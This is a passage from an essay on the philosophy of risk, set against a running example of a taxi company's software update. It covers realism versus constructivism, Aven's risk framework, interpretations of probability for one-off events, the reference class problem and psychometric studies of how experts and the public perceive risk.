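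Kunreuther and Slovic have a better case for reactors and chemicals. People can count the miners who died in 1950, but a risk concerns what may happen, and there may never be a count to compare with a nuclear engineer's estimate. A reactor could run for forty years without a meltdown whether the probability was one in ten thousand a year or one in ten million. The engineer therefore still needs judgement after everyone has agreed on the question. But like Valverde's objection, this shows only that nobody can check her estimate, and it would take a further argument to show that there is no correct answer.

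Adams suggests one such argument when he says that debates about dangers such as global warming are debates about the future, "which does not exist except in our imaginations". If he is right, someone who tries to measure next year's risk seems to be measuring something imaginary. But what makes next year dangerous often exists already, like the undiscovered fault in the taxis' software. Part of what determines a risk does lie in the future, including how many people will cycle and what the weather will be like.

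Kunreuther and Slovic have trouble avoiding the idea of real risk. Early in their paper, they say that "serious risks" from floods, hurricanes and earthquakes arouse relatively little public concern. They may just mean risks that experts assess as serious, in which case they are comparing the experts' judgement with the public's. Otherwise, they are saying that these risks are serious whether or not the public thinks so, which sounds very much like realism about risk.

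### Facts and values in the same statement

Carolan thinks that the contrast between actual and perceived risk confuses what exists with what people know, a mistake that the philosopher Roy Bhaskar called the "epistemic fallacy". Calling an estimate "the actual risk" hides the fact that someone had to make it. Even a reading on a radon detector is only a number until someone interprets it as a measure of radon, a radioactive gas. Carolan doesn't doubt that the hazards are real, and he says that ultraviolet light from the sun can cause skin cancer.

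A constructivist who argues that risk must be a human product because every statement about risk is one makes the same mistake in the other direction, confusing what exists with what people know. Carolan avoids this by treating risks as statements of probability about future events. Statements need someone to make them, so on his view the villagers were in danger from their well but not at risk until somebody estimated the probability. He can use the word that way, but then the claim that risks depend on people follows from his definition, and we learn nothing new about wells from it. Ylönen and Aven (2023), in *A framework for understanding risk*, treat what reality is and how people can know about it as separate questions. Someone can therefore be a realist about the arsenic and still think that everything chemists know about it depends partly on social processes.

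The philosopher Helene Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, questions whether an assessment that involves values must fail to be objective. She points out that people in this debate often take "objectivity" to mean an analysis that is impartial, dispassionate and free of values. Drawing on a more context-bound interpretation from feminist epistemology, she argues that the ideal is worth keeping even though every description of a risk involves value judgements and emotions. The incinerator shows why this is plausible. All inspectors have to choose where to test and whose body to assume, but those who publish these choices and let both the residents and the owners attack them are more objective than those who quietly test wherever they expect the lowest reading. However, an assessment can be objective in this sense without there being an objective risk for it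 to match, so Hermansson's argument supports the realist only in part.

In his 2010 paper, Hansson describes pure realism and pure constructivism as failed attempts to remove much of the complexity from the concept of risk. He thinks risk contains both facts and values, and that the real challenge is to identify them in each statement about risk and understand how they combine. For example, when someone says that American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970, the numbers of deaths, miners and tons of coal are facts, but the choice to compare deaths with coal produced rather than with the number of miners is a value judgement. So is the choice to leave out miners who died slowly of lung disease. A union official can therefore accept all the numbers and still reject the statement because she thinks deaths should be compared with the number of miners.

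We can divide the spokesman's claim about the taxis in the same way. His crash records are facts, and his decision to give every injury the same weight, whoever suffers it, is a value judgement. But he also assumes that next month's software will behave like last month's. This is a belief about the world that may be false, and it doesn't appear in his figures.

### Aven's distinction between a risk and its description

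Terje Aven, who with Renn criticized Rosa's definition, has tried to account for such assumptions. He separates risk itself from descriptions of risk. Risk itself has three components, which he writes as (A,C,U). A stands for events, such as a gas leak on an offshore oil platform, C for their consequences, such as deaths among the crew, and U for the uncertainty about whether the events will happen and what the consequences will be. People face risk in this sense whenever they drive a car, even if nobody has calculated a probability.

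Aven's definition of risk has to include consequences as well as uncertainty. In a large country, the number of road deaths barely changes from year to year, so there is little uncertainty about next year's total. If risk were only uncertainty, the risk from traffic would be small even though thousands of people were going to die.

Probabilities belong to the description of a risk. When the probabilities are credences, Aven writes the description as (A,C,U,P,K), where P is the analyst's probability and K is her background knowledge (the data, models and assumptions she relies on). As Aven explains it, an analyst who gives a gas leak on a platform a probability of 0.1 is as uncertain about the leak as she would be about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are red. If she then learns that a valve is corroded, K changes and P probably will too, even though the platform itself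 has not changed.

An analyst can put some of her assumptions into the calculation but never all of them, so she can never get rid of K. Aven gives the example of an assessment of an investment project that assumes an oil price of $100 a barrel. The actual price could be very different, so the analysts might replace the single figure with a range of prices and a probability for each. But those probabilities would rest on further assumptions, for instance that the future will resemble the years in their database.

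This accepts much of Kunreuther and Slovic's argument. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), where Aven works, a speaker says that it is not controversial to call risk a social construction if "risk" means the results of a risk assessment. Even when an analyst says that a disaster has a likelihood below 1%, and that the knowledge behind this figure is strong, both claims are judgements. The remaining dispute is whether there is also a risk for the assessment to describe. Aven thinks there is, namely (A,C,U).

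### The divers

Aven uses the case of offshore oil divers to show why K matters. He imagines an analyst in the 1970s estimating the probability that a diver will develop health problems from the work over the next 30 years. There are no strong signs of trouble, so she settles on 1%. The figure is invented, but many of the divers did suffer severe health problems.

If the 1% was an estimate of the share of divers who would become ill, it was wrong. Aven allows the analyst to treat a frequency as a real but unknown quantity, estimate it, and say how far off the estimate may be. If half of 1,000 divers fell ill, to take another invented figure, the true share was 50% and her estimate was too low by a factor of fifty.

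If the 1% was a credence, it is harder to say what was wrong with it. She was reporting how uncertain she was, given what she knew, and may have done so accurately. Aven holds that it makes no sense to be uncertain about one's own subjective probability, since there is no true value for it to match. He can still say that the 1% led to poor predictions and rested on little understanding of what diving does to the body.

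Two analysts could have arrived at 1% for very different reasons. One might have had good evidence that deep diving harms only the occasional diver with an unusual weakness, about 10 in 1,000. The other might have had no idea what deep diving does to people, and thought there was a 98% chance that it was harmless and a 2% chance that it would injure half of all divers. For any one diver, that also comes to 1%, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. But the second analyst thought there was a 1 in 50 chance of mass illness, which the first thought was next to impossible.

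The outcome therefore counts heavily against the first analyst's view of diving and much less against the second's. The second analyst was ill-informed but not necessarily unreasonable, since nobody may have had better evidence at the time. But she would have misled the diving companies if she had told them only "1%". The same figure could also mislead people about the taxis. If an engineer says there is a 1% chance that a given car has a dangerous fault, he may mean that about ten of the company's thousand cars have a bad sensor. Or he may mean that there is a 1% chance that the latest update has put the same fault into all of them.

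### Whether uncertainty exists objectively

Aven claims that risk, as he defines it, exists "objectively", by which he means that people would broadly agree about it. He argues that no one with normal senses would dispute that a fire exists independently of what an assessor knows or perceives, and that no one would dispute that future events and their consequences are unknown. In his view, they are unknown because nobody can accurately foresee the future, so this doesn't depend on what any particular person knows.

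A realist wants more than broad agreement, because a whole group can be wrong, as the medieval villagers were when they all agreed that the water was safe. Aven could reply that people everywhere, not just in one village, agree that the future is unknown, and that they are right. That seems true, but then the claim is objective because it is correct, and the agreement adds little.

The uncertainty itself raises a bigger difficulty because, unlike a fire, it can't exist without somebody to be uncertain. Hansson's walker doesn't know whether the grass snake will poison her, while a zoologist standing next to her knows that it won't. By Aven's definition, then, it seems that the same snake poses a risk to her or not depending on whose knowledge we use. The walker's uncertainty is an objective fact, but so is a resident's belief that the taxis will kill five people a year, and nobody would call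 that figure an actual risk.

Aven could say that U covers only what nobody can foresee. This would deal with the snake example, because the zoologist can foresee that the snake won't poison anyone. But U would then depend on how much anyone could know, which was also the problem with Stefánsson's perfect predictor.

Even if the uncertainty is objective, that doesn't determine how large a risk is. Aven and Renn complained that if risk is a state of the world, as Rosa thought, nobody can say whether a risk is high or low. Aven's argument for objectivity has a similar problem, because the future is unknown for a bicycle ride as well as for a nuclear power station. An analyst who says that one is more uncertain than the other is describing the uncertainty, and her description depends on what she knows. The taxi company's spokesman could therefore adopt Aven's definition and truthfully tell the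 council that the taxis pose an actual risk. But if he adds that the risk is small, he is describing it, and the council should ask what his description is based on.

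## Whether a one-off event has a true probability

The taxi company will install next month's software update once. The update will either cause a fatal crash or not, and nobody can rerun the month to see how often it does. Suppose an engineer says the probability of a fatal crash is 1 in 100. If she is describing an actual risk, something must make her statement true. The usual candidates are a frequency, a propensity and a credence, but each has trouble with an event that happens only once.

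### Frequencies, propensities and credences

On the frequency view, a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads if half of its tosses land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), an entry by the philosopher Alan Hájek, shows that this view gives implausible results when there are few tosses. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, so its probability of heads can't be anything in between. A coin tossed an odd number of times can't be fair, because it can't land heads exactly half the time. And a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads at all, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

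Some frequentists therefore define probability as the share of tosses that would land heads if the tossing went on forever. But any real coin would eventually wear out, and there may be no fact about how the remaining tosses would have gone. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed a version of this view in detail, accepted that it gives no probabilities for single cases. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to one person. By his standard, the engineer's statement about the update is neither true nor false.

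Propensity theories are meant to allow single events to have probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed one in 1957, partly because physicists say things like "this radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years". On such a theory, the update may have a tendency of strength 0.01 to cause a fatal crash, and then the engineer is right even though the company installs it only once. But the strength of the tendency is hard to determine. If a second engineer says it is 0.03, a month with or without a crash is compatible with both figures. Critics also object that calling this property a "propensity" does little to explain what it is.

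The philosopher Paul Humphreys found a further problem with propensities. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive for her disease, but it makes no sense to say that a positive result has a propensity to have come from a sick patient, because the person tested was already sick or healthy when she took the test. Yet her doctor wants to know the probability that she is sick, given the positive result. So even if propensities exist, some ordinary statements about probability must be about something else.

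Credences apply to one-off events without difficulty. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti measured them by bets. If the engineer would willingly either buy or sell, for 1p, a ticket that pays £1 in the event of a fatal crash, her credence in the crash is 0.01. The method isn't perfect. *De Finetti was Right* (Nau, 2001) points out that betting prices can also depend on how much a person would value the money in each outcome. Hájek gives the extreme example of a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end.

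A more serious objection, which Thompson raised against Valverde, is that treating probabilities as credences makes probability statements true too easily. If "1 in 100" just means that the engineer is 1% confident, a colleague who says "1 in 2" may also be telling the truth, and the two don't contradict each other.

### A coin that has already landed

David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, likes to ask people for the probability that a coin will land heads. They say 50–50. He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it up and asks again. Most people hesitate before they repeat "50–50". Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, an essay by Spiegelhalter that first appeared in 2024, explains that no randomness remains at this point, only the other person's ignorance. Statisticians call uncertainty about how a chance process will turn out "aleatory" and uncertainty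 from ignorance "epistemic", and they express both as probabilities. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on trusting him.

The covered coin shows that it can make sense to give a probability for an outcome that is already settled. A realist can accept this and say that "50–50" described the coin before the toss and only the audience's ignorance afterwards.

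Spiegelhalter's case against her rests more on examples like the weather forecast. A forecaster may predict tomorrow's temperature, the wind speed and a 70% probability of rain. The next day, anyone can measure the temperature and the wind, but no "probability-ometer" can show whether 70% was right. Spiegelhalter concludes that in most fields, including risk analysis, people who state probabilities are not estimating a true value. He sets aside subatomic physics, where events may happen with fixed probabilities and no cause. He also thinks it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for devices such as dice and roulette wheels, for large collections of gas molecules, and for the inheritance of genes, because these processes are so complicated and repeat so often that they produce stable proportions.

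As with Valverde's line, the lack of a probability-ometer shows only that nobody can check the 70% directly. Spiegelhalter's list of exceptions also looks too short. If gas molecules qualify, the careless drivers in Pidgeon's Cardiff example probably should too. But the exceptions all depend on repetition, so they don't support the realist's claim about next month's update.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Spiegelhalter is wrong to single out probability. In a blog post that takes Spiegelhalter's title, *Why probability probably doesn’t exist (but it is useful to act like it does)* (2025), he agrees that probability doesn't exist, but only in the sense that straight lines and angles don't. All of them belong to mathematical models, and the angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth isn't flat. One of his readers replied that a triangle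 is the same after he has measured it, whereas the probability that the Seattle Mariners won yesterday's baseball game had gone from 0.54 to 1. The reader has a point, because the angles of a real triangle are close to some value whether or not anyone looks, but for most one-off events it is unclear what the probability in the model is supposed to be close to.

### What de Finetti meant

Spiegelhalter traces his view to de Finetti, whose *Theory of Probability* was being translated by Spiegelhalter's mentor when Spiegelhalter was a student. In its 1974 preface, de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to older beliefs in the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. The blog post *Probability Does Not Exist Part III* reproduces the passage.

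Spiegelhalter concludes in his essay that probability probably does not exist in the everyday world, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, replies that this turns probability into a convenient fiction, and that de Finetti never held this view. De Finetti denied only that probabilities exist in the world as masses and temperatures do. He thought that people really have degrees of belief, and that the laws of probability are the logic those beliefs must follow to be coherent.

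Costa seems right about de Finetti but a little unfair to Spiegelhalter, who doesn't doubt that people have credences. For Spiegelhalter, the useful fiction is objective chance. Just before his closing line, he says that we should act as if *objective chances* were driving events, and his reason is a theorem that de Finetti proved. De Finetti may not have minded the appeal to usefulness, since Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*, describes him as a strong pragmatist throughout his life.

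### How a long record brings people together

Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of drug pump, and each use either harms the patient or doesn't. A doctor judges the uses "exchangeable" if the order of harmful and harmless uses doesn't affect the probabilities she gives. For example, she thinks the third use is just as likely to be the only harmful one in the first hundred as the ninetieth is. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of uses exchangeable has the same credences about them as someone who believes that every use has the same unknown chance of harm and that the uses don't influence each other, and who assigns probabilities to the possible values of that chance. The doctor will therefore make the same predictions and bets as that person, even if she doesn't believe in objective chances.

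Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, both judge the uses exchangeable. Anna knows nothing about such pumps and treats every chance of harm from 0 to 1 as equally probable. This is a Beta(1,1) distribution, and it gives her an initial estimate of 1/2 for the chance that the next use will harm someone. Ben has heard that pumps like this are fairly safe, so he starts from a Beta(1,99) distribution, which puts most of the probability on small chances and gives an initial estimate of 1/100.

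The two numbers in brackets act as counts of imaginary past uses, harmful and harmless. Anna starts as if she had seen one harmful use and one harmless one, and Ben as if he had seen one harmful use and 99 harmless ones. As real uses come in, each adds them to the imaginary ones and uses the harmful share of the total as the estimate. After *n* uses without harm, Anna's estimate is 1/(*n* + 2) and Ben's is 1/(*n* + 100). Anna's formula is equivalent to a rule that the French mathematician Laplace published two centuries ago.

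| Uses so far, all harmless | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | Anna's estimate divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/100 | 50 |
| 100 | 1/102 | 1/200 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,002 | 1/1,100 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,002 | 1/10,100 | 1.01 |

Before the first use, their estimates differ fiftyfold, and after 10,000 uses they differ by about 1%. They converge because the record outweighs the opinions they started with, not because either has persuaded the other.

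The rarer the harm and the stronger the initial opinions, the longer the record has to be. If a third doctor, Clara, starts from Beta(1, 999,999), her initial estimate is one in a million. After 10,000 harmless uses it is 1/1,010,000, still about a hundred times lower than Anna's. Anna and Ben now agree, but the record gives Clara little reason to move toward their estimate, because she already expected 10,000 uses to be harmless.

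The doctors must also keep judging the uses exchangeable. If the manufacturer changes the pump's software after the 10,000th use, Anna may treat the next use as number 10,001 in the same series, while Ben may treat it as near the start of a new one. They can't use de Finetti's theorem to decide who is right.

A realist would say that Anna and Ben agree because both are approaching the pump's real chance of harm. De Finetti would say that they agree because they have seen the same record and both treat its order as irrelevant. His theorem ensures that the two accounts lead to the same predictions, so no record of the pump's performance could decide between them. The difference matters when there is no record, because the realist must then say that at least one of the estimates 1/2 and 1/100 is wrong, whereas de Finetti can say that neither doctor has made a mistake.

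### The choice of a reference class

Ben based his starting estimate on "pumps like this", but the new pump resembles different pumps in different ways. Perhaps the manufacturer's pumps have caused harm in one use in 100, and pumps with the same type of alarm in one use in 1,000. If the hospital insists on pumps that match in every respect, it has only the new one, which nobody has used. The group of cases from which someone takes a frequency is called a reference class, and the problem of choosing one is called the reference class problem. Hájek illustrates it with his own chances of living to 80. He belongs to the class of men, the class of non-smokers and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs between these classes.

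Many philosophers have treated this as a fatal objection to the frequency view in particular. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every informative interpretation of probability. If a probability is the propensity of a type of situation, we have to specify which type this situation belongs to. "This coin, tossed by hand" may have a different propensity from "this coin, tossed with exactly this force". People who think of probabilities as credences can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent credence, but Hájek calls this a "no-theory" theory because it doesn't make clear why probabilities should guide anyone. If they add that credences ought to fit the known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies.

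Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had suggested that doctors treat an individual patient's probabilities as credences, which would avoid some of these problems. Devanesan replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations to base her credence on.

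Hájek himself proposes that every probability is conditional. A pump has no unconditional probability of causing harm, just as a town has no distance except from somewhere else. It has one probability given its manufacturer and another given its alarm, and these don't conflict. He concedes that this doesn't settle the practical question of which probability the hospital should act on.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for a large set of individual predictions, though they can't solve it for any one individual. A hospital that predicts the outcomes of 100,000 patients can check its predicted probabilities against what happens to men, smokers and patients over 70, but these checks can't show which probability is the true one for a particular patient.

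### Knight's uncertainty and the Bayesian answer

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" only for uncertainty people can measure, and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Decision theorists make a similar distinction between deciding under risk and deciding under uncertainty. In Knight's terms, the pump presents a risk after 10,000 uses, while the taxi update presents an uncertainty, and the engineer's "1 in 100" looks like a measurement even though nobody has made one.

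Bayesians, who treat probabilities as credences and revise them as evidence comes in, answer that people who have to make decisions can't avoid such numbers. In 1926 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey showed how to work out a person's credences from their preferences. For example, a woman would rather go to a concert than a play, and doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands. She can choose either "concert if heads, play if tails" or "play if heads, concert if tails". If she has no preference between the two, her credence in heads is 1/2. Ramsey used choices like this to build a scale of how much a person wants various things, which he then used to find their other credences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had a definite probability for every relevant event. If the council's preferences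 satisfy those conditions, it acts as if it had put a number on the danger of the update, even if it refuses to name one.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break Savage's conditions and don't seem foolish. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. If they were acting on credences, they would have to give red and black in the second urn less than 1/2 each, although one of the two must come up. Knight's defenders can say that these people are reasonably avoiding unknown odds. Some philosophers allow for this with imprecise credences, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4".

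Part of Knight's distinction survives even if the Bayesians are right that everyone has a credence. Anna's initial credence that the pump will harm the next patient is 1/2, the same as her credence that a coin she knows to be fair will land heads. One harmless use lowers the first to 1/3, but a toss that lands tails leaves the second at 1/2, because she had almost no evidence about the pump and already knew the coin was fair. If the engineer tells the council "1 in 100", the council can reasonably ask how much a single bad week would change her estimate.

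### Risk as closeness

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard's account of risk lets a realist say that one-off events have actual risks without saying that those risks are probabilities. It relies on the idea of a "possible world", which is a complete way that things could have gone. A world is close to ours if little would have to change for things to go that way. In *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022), an event is a high risk if it happens in a close world. Pritchard imagines a lottery that everybody has to enter and whose winner dies a gruesome death. Each person's probability of dying is tiny, but he says that everyone is at high risk because a few balls would only have to fall slightly differently for any one of them to win. He also thinks that a backup safety system at a nuclear power station makes a disaster more remote as well as less probable, because more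 would have to go wrong.

Pritchard's main argument compares two hidden bombs. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are the same for both bombs, but says the first is clearly far riskier.

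Ebert, Smith and Durbach put these cases to 105 people in *Varieties of Risk* (2020). Most judged the risks equal, although people tended to prefer the second bomb. Those who did may have doubted the stipulated odds. When Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker about a football result like the one in the example, he quoted 5,000 to 1. Three independent events at those odds would all happen about once in 125 billion times, so anyone who found the second bomb less alarming could have been judging by probability alone.

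A bigger difficulty is that no world is closer to the actual world than itself, so on Pritchard's account everything that actually happens had the highest possible risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone about to drill into the wall of an old house that may contain asbestos. If it does, the risk of asbestos is already as high as it can be, even if only one such house in a thousand has any. Pritchard replies that the actual risk differs from a reasonable assessment of it on limited information, and that people can use his account to make such assessments. Grossi, in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts the odd result and recommends keeping both the modal and the probabilistic notions of risk.

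Pritchard's reply doesn't help the taxi company's spokesman. If the update is going to cause a fatal crash, its actual risk in Pritchard's sense is already at the maximum. The spokesman could truthfully call that risk small only if there will be no crash, and if he knew that, he would have little reason to talk about risk. As Hansson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also unclear how to measure the distance between possible worlds.

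### How a credence can be wrong without a true value

Even if the update has no true probability, the council can still criticise an estimate of it, because a credence can go wrong in other ways. The simplest is incoherence. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. His credences make 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

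He is also further from the truth than he needs to be. We can measure this by taking the square of each credence's distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false, and adding the results, so a lower score is better. His score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. The philosopher James Joyce, generalising a theorem of de Finetti's, proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative is closer to the truth whatever happens.

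Coherence alone permits absurd credences, as the grass snake example showed, so Bayesians add a rule about evidence. When people learn something, their new credence in any claim should equal the credence they previously had in it on the supposition that what they learned was true. If Anna still says 1/2 after 10,000 harmless uses, she has broken this rule, because her original credences committed her to 1/10,002.

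The rule doesn't determine where Anna should have started. Some philosophers think the evidence settles this, or at least narrows it down. In a criminal investigation, there seems to be a fact about how strongly the evidence points to each suspect, whatever the detectives believe. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, points out that the evidence may count strongly against a theory even if everybody is irrationally certain of it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that two rational people with the same information should ideally assign the same probabilities. Costa presents him as an ally of de Finetti, but the two disagree here, since de Finetti required only that a person's probabilities be coherent.

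Evidence can be too thin to pick out one number. Suppose all anyone knows is that a factory makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. If all lengths are equally probable, the probability that the next cube has an edge of half a foot or less is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot or less, so if all areas up to one square foot are equally probable, the answer is 1/4. The same reasoning about volume gives 1/8. Nothing in the evidence favours length over area or volume. It seems more plausible that evidence rules out some credences but doesn't always pick one of the rest. The pump's first 10,000 uses rule out a credence of 1/2. Before the first use, Anna and Ben could reasonably have held different credences even if they had read all the same reports.

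Known chances give firmer guidance. The philosopher David Lewis set out what he called the Principal Principle in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). It says, roughly, that someone who knows an event has a chance of 1/50 should have a credence of 1/50 that it will happen, unless she has more direct information about the outcome. Spiegelhalter has such information after he looks at the coin, so he no longer has to say 1/2.

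Lewis later suggested that chances are the probabilities in whichever system of laws best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the whole history of the world. This allows some one-off events to have a true probability. If only one atom of some rare kind ever exists, it can still have a definite chance of decaying within a year, because a simple law that covers many other atoms covers it too. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer, 2004) notes that the most important theories in fundamental physics posit chances. But nobody knows of a law that gives software updates a chance of causing a fatal crash, so the council can't use the Principal Principle to decide how confident to be that the next update will cause one.

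Forecasts can still be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If it rained on only 40 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 70%, something is wrong with her forecasts, and we can tell this without measuring the true probability of rain on any one day. Spiegelhalter's favourite definition of probability is close to this idea. If the forecaster says 70% for tomorrow, then tomorrow is one of all the occasions on which she says 70%, and it should rain on 70% of them. Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

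No single forecast can be well or badly calibrated, so the council would have to judge the engineer by her other forecasts. If her probabilities of a serious fault in 200 earlier updates matched the outcomes well, the council has good reason to listen to her about another routine update. But if the next update replaces the whole driving system, the council has to decide whether her forecast belongs with the other 200, which is the reference class problem again.

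## Whether dread, consent and fairness are part of a risk

The taxi company's engineer may be very good at estimating how likely the next update is to cause a crash. But the residents also complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to share the streets with the cars, and her estimate doesn't address that. Either this complaint isn't about the risk, or a risk includes more than how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

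In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon found that people make large errors about how many others die of various causes. They also found that people's ratings of how risky something is depend on much more than deaths. Only the first finding clearly shows a mistake, though both are easily taken as proof that the public misperceives risk.

### Guessing how many people die

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, compared people's beliefs about 41 causes of death with American records. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. For each pair, people said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen person in the United States, and how many times more likely. Because the question specifies the population, the answers can be right or wrong.

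People could usually pick the more common cause of death when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the league members thought strokes were the more likely cause. Most students knew that motor accidents kill more people than diabetes, but on average they estimated the ratio at 356 to 1, when it was about 1.4 to 1.

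In another experiment, the researchers told one group that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from the other causes. The table shows some of the group's average estimates. They are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few huge guesses.

| Cause | Deaths per year in the records | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
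| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The group overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Their exact estimates depended partly on the death toll they were given as a starting point, since a second group, told only that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes. But the second group also underestimated deaths from heart disease, putting them at about 22,000 a year.

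People also tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, compared with less dramatic causes that kill about as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common a cause of death is by how easily they can remember or imagine examples. In 184 issues of the local newspaper, they counted reports of 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide killed more Americans than homicide did. These counts fit their explanation but don't prove that newspapers caused the errors. Whatever the cause, someone who thinks that floods kill more people than asthma is wrong, and she could learn this from a table of deaths.

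### Rating how risky things are

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked a group of experts and three lay groups (students, league members and Active Club members) to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Participants then gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky got 200. The students and league members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. Compared with the lay groups, the experts rated nuclear power as much less risky, and X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier.

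Technical estimates of annual deaths were available for 25 of the items. The experts' average ratings followed these closely, with a correlation of 0.92, while the correlations for the lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62. However, the estimates for power plants came from uncertain calculations about processes that nobody fully understood, not from counts of known victims.

The researchers also asked people to rate each item on nine characteristics, including how much they dreaded it, whether those exposed had a choice, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. They could predict the students' and league members' average ratings of riskiness almost perfectly from dread, lethality and people's own estimates of the deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one. The experts' ratings of riskiness weren't related to any of the nine characteristics.

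Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale, but beliefs about deaths also mattered. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer, and put the odds against it at about two million to one in any year. The researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's rating and its estimated annual deaths. So the lay rating rested partly on a possibly false belief about how bad an accident could be.

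For the other hazards, the results don't show whether lay people meant something broader than deaths by "risk", or were trying to judge deaths and used dread as a clue because they didn't know the figures.

### Doubts about the contrast between experts and the public

*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) points out that most such studies average the ratings over all participants before analysing them. Averaging hides the differences between people and makes the link between perceived risk and characteristics such as dread look stronger than it is. Characteristics that predict a group's average rating almost perfectly may therefore explain little about why a particular person is worried.

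Sjöberg argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that researchers had measured dread badly and that it has little power to explain perceived risk. He also argued that experts' risk perceptions have the same structure and level as the public's, except that experts responsible for managing a risk judge it to be drastically smaller. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study in which Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg asked experts on nuclear waste and radiation about various hazards. The experts rated everything connected with nuclear technology as low in risk but thought radon as risky as the public did. If knowledge of radiation alone explained their calm about nuclear waste, we would expect them to differ from the public about radon too, unless the public was right about it.

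Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. One problem was that the experts and lay people differed in more than expertise. For example, in Gutteling and Kuttschreuter's later study of the millennium computer bug, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay people, and the experts were on average ten years younger. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, only one earlier study had tested accuracy, with 15 experts from various fields. Their own study compared insurance underwriters with students and found that the underwriters did only modestly better.

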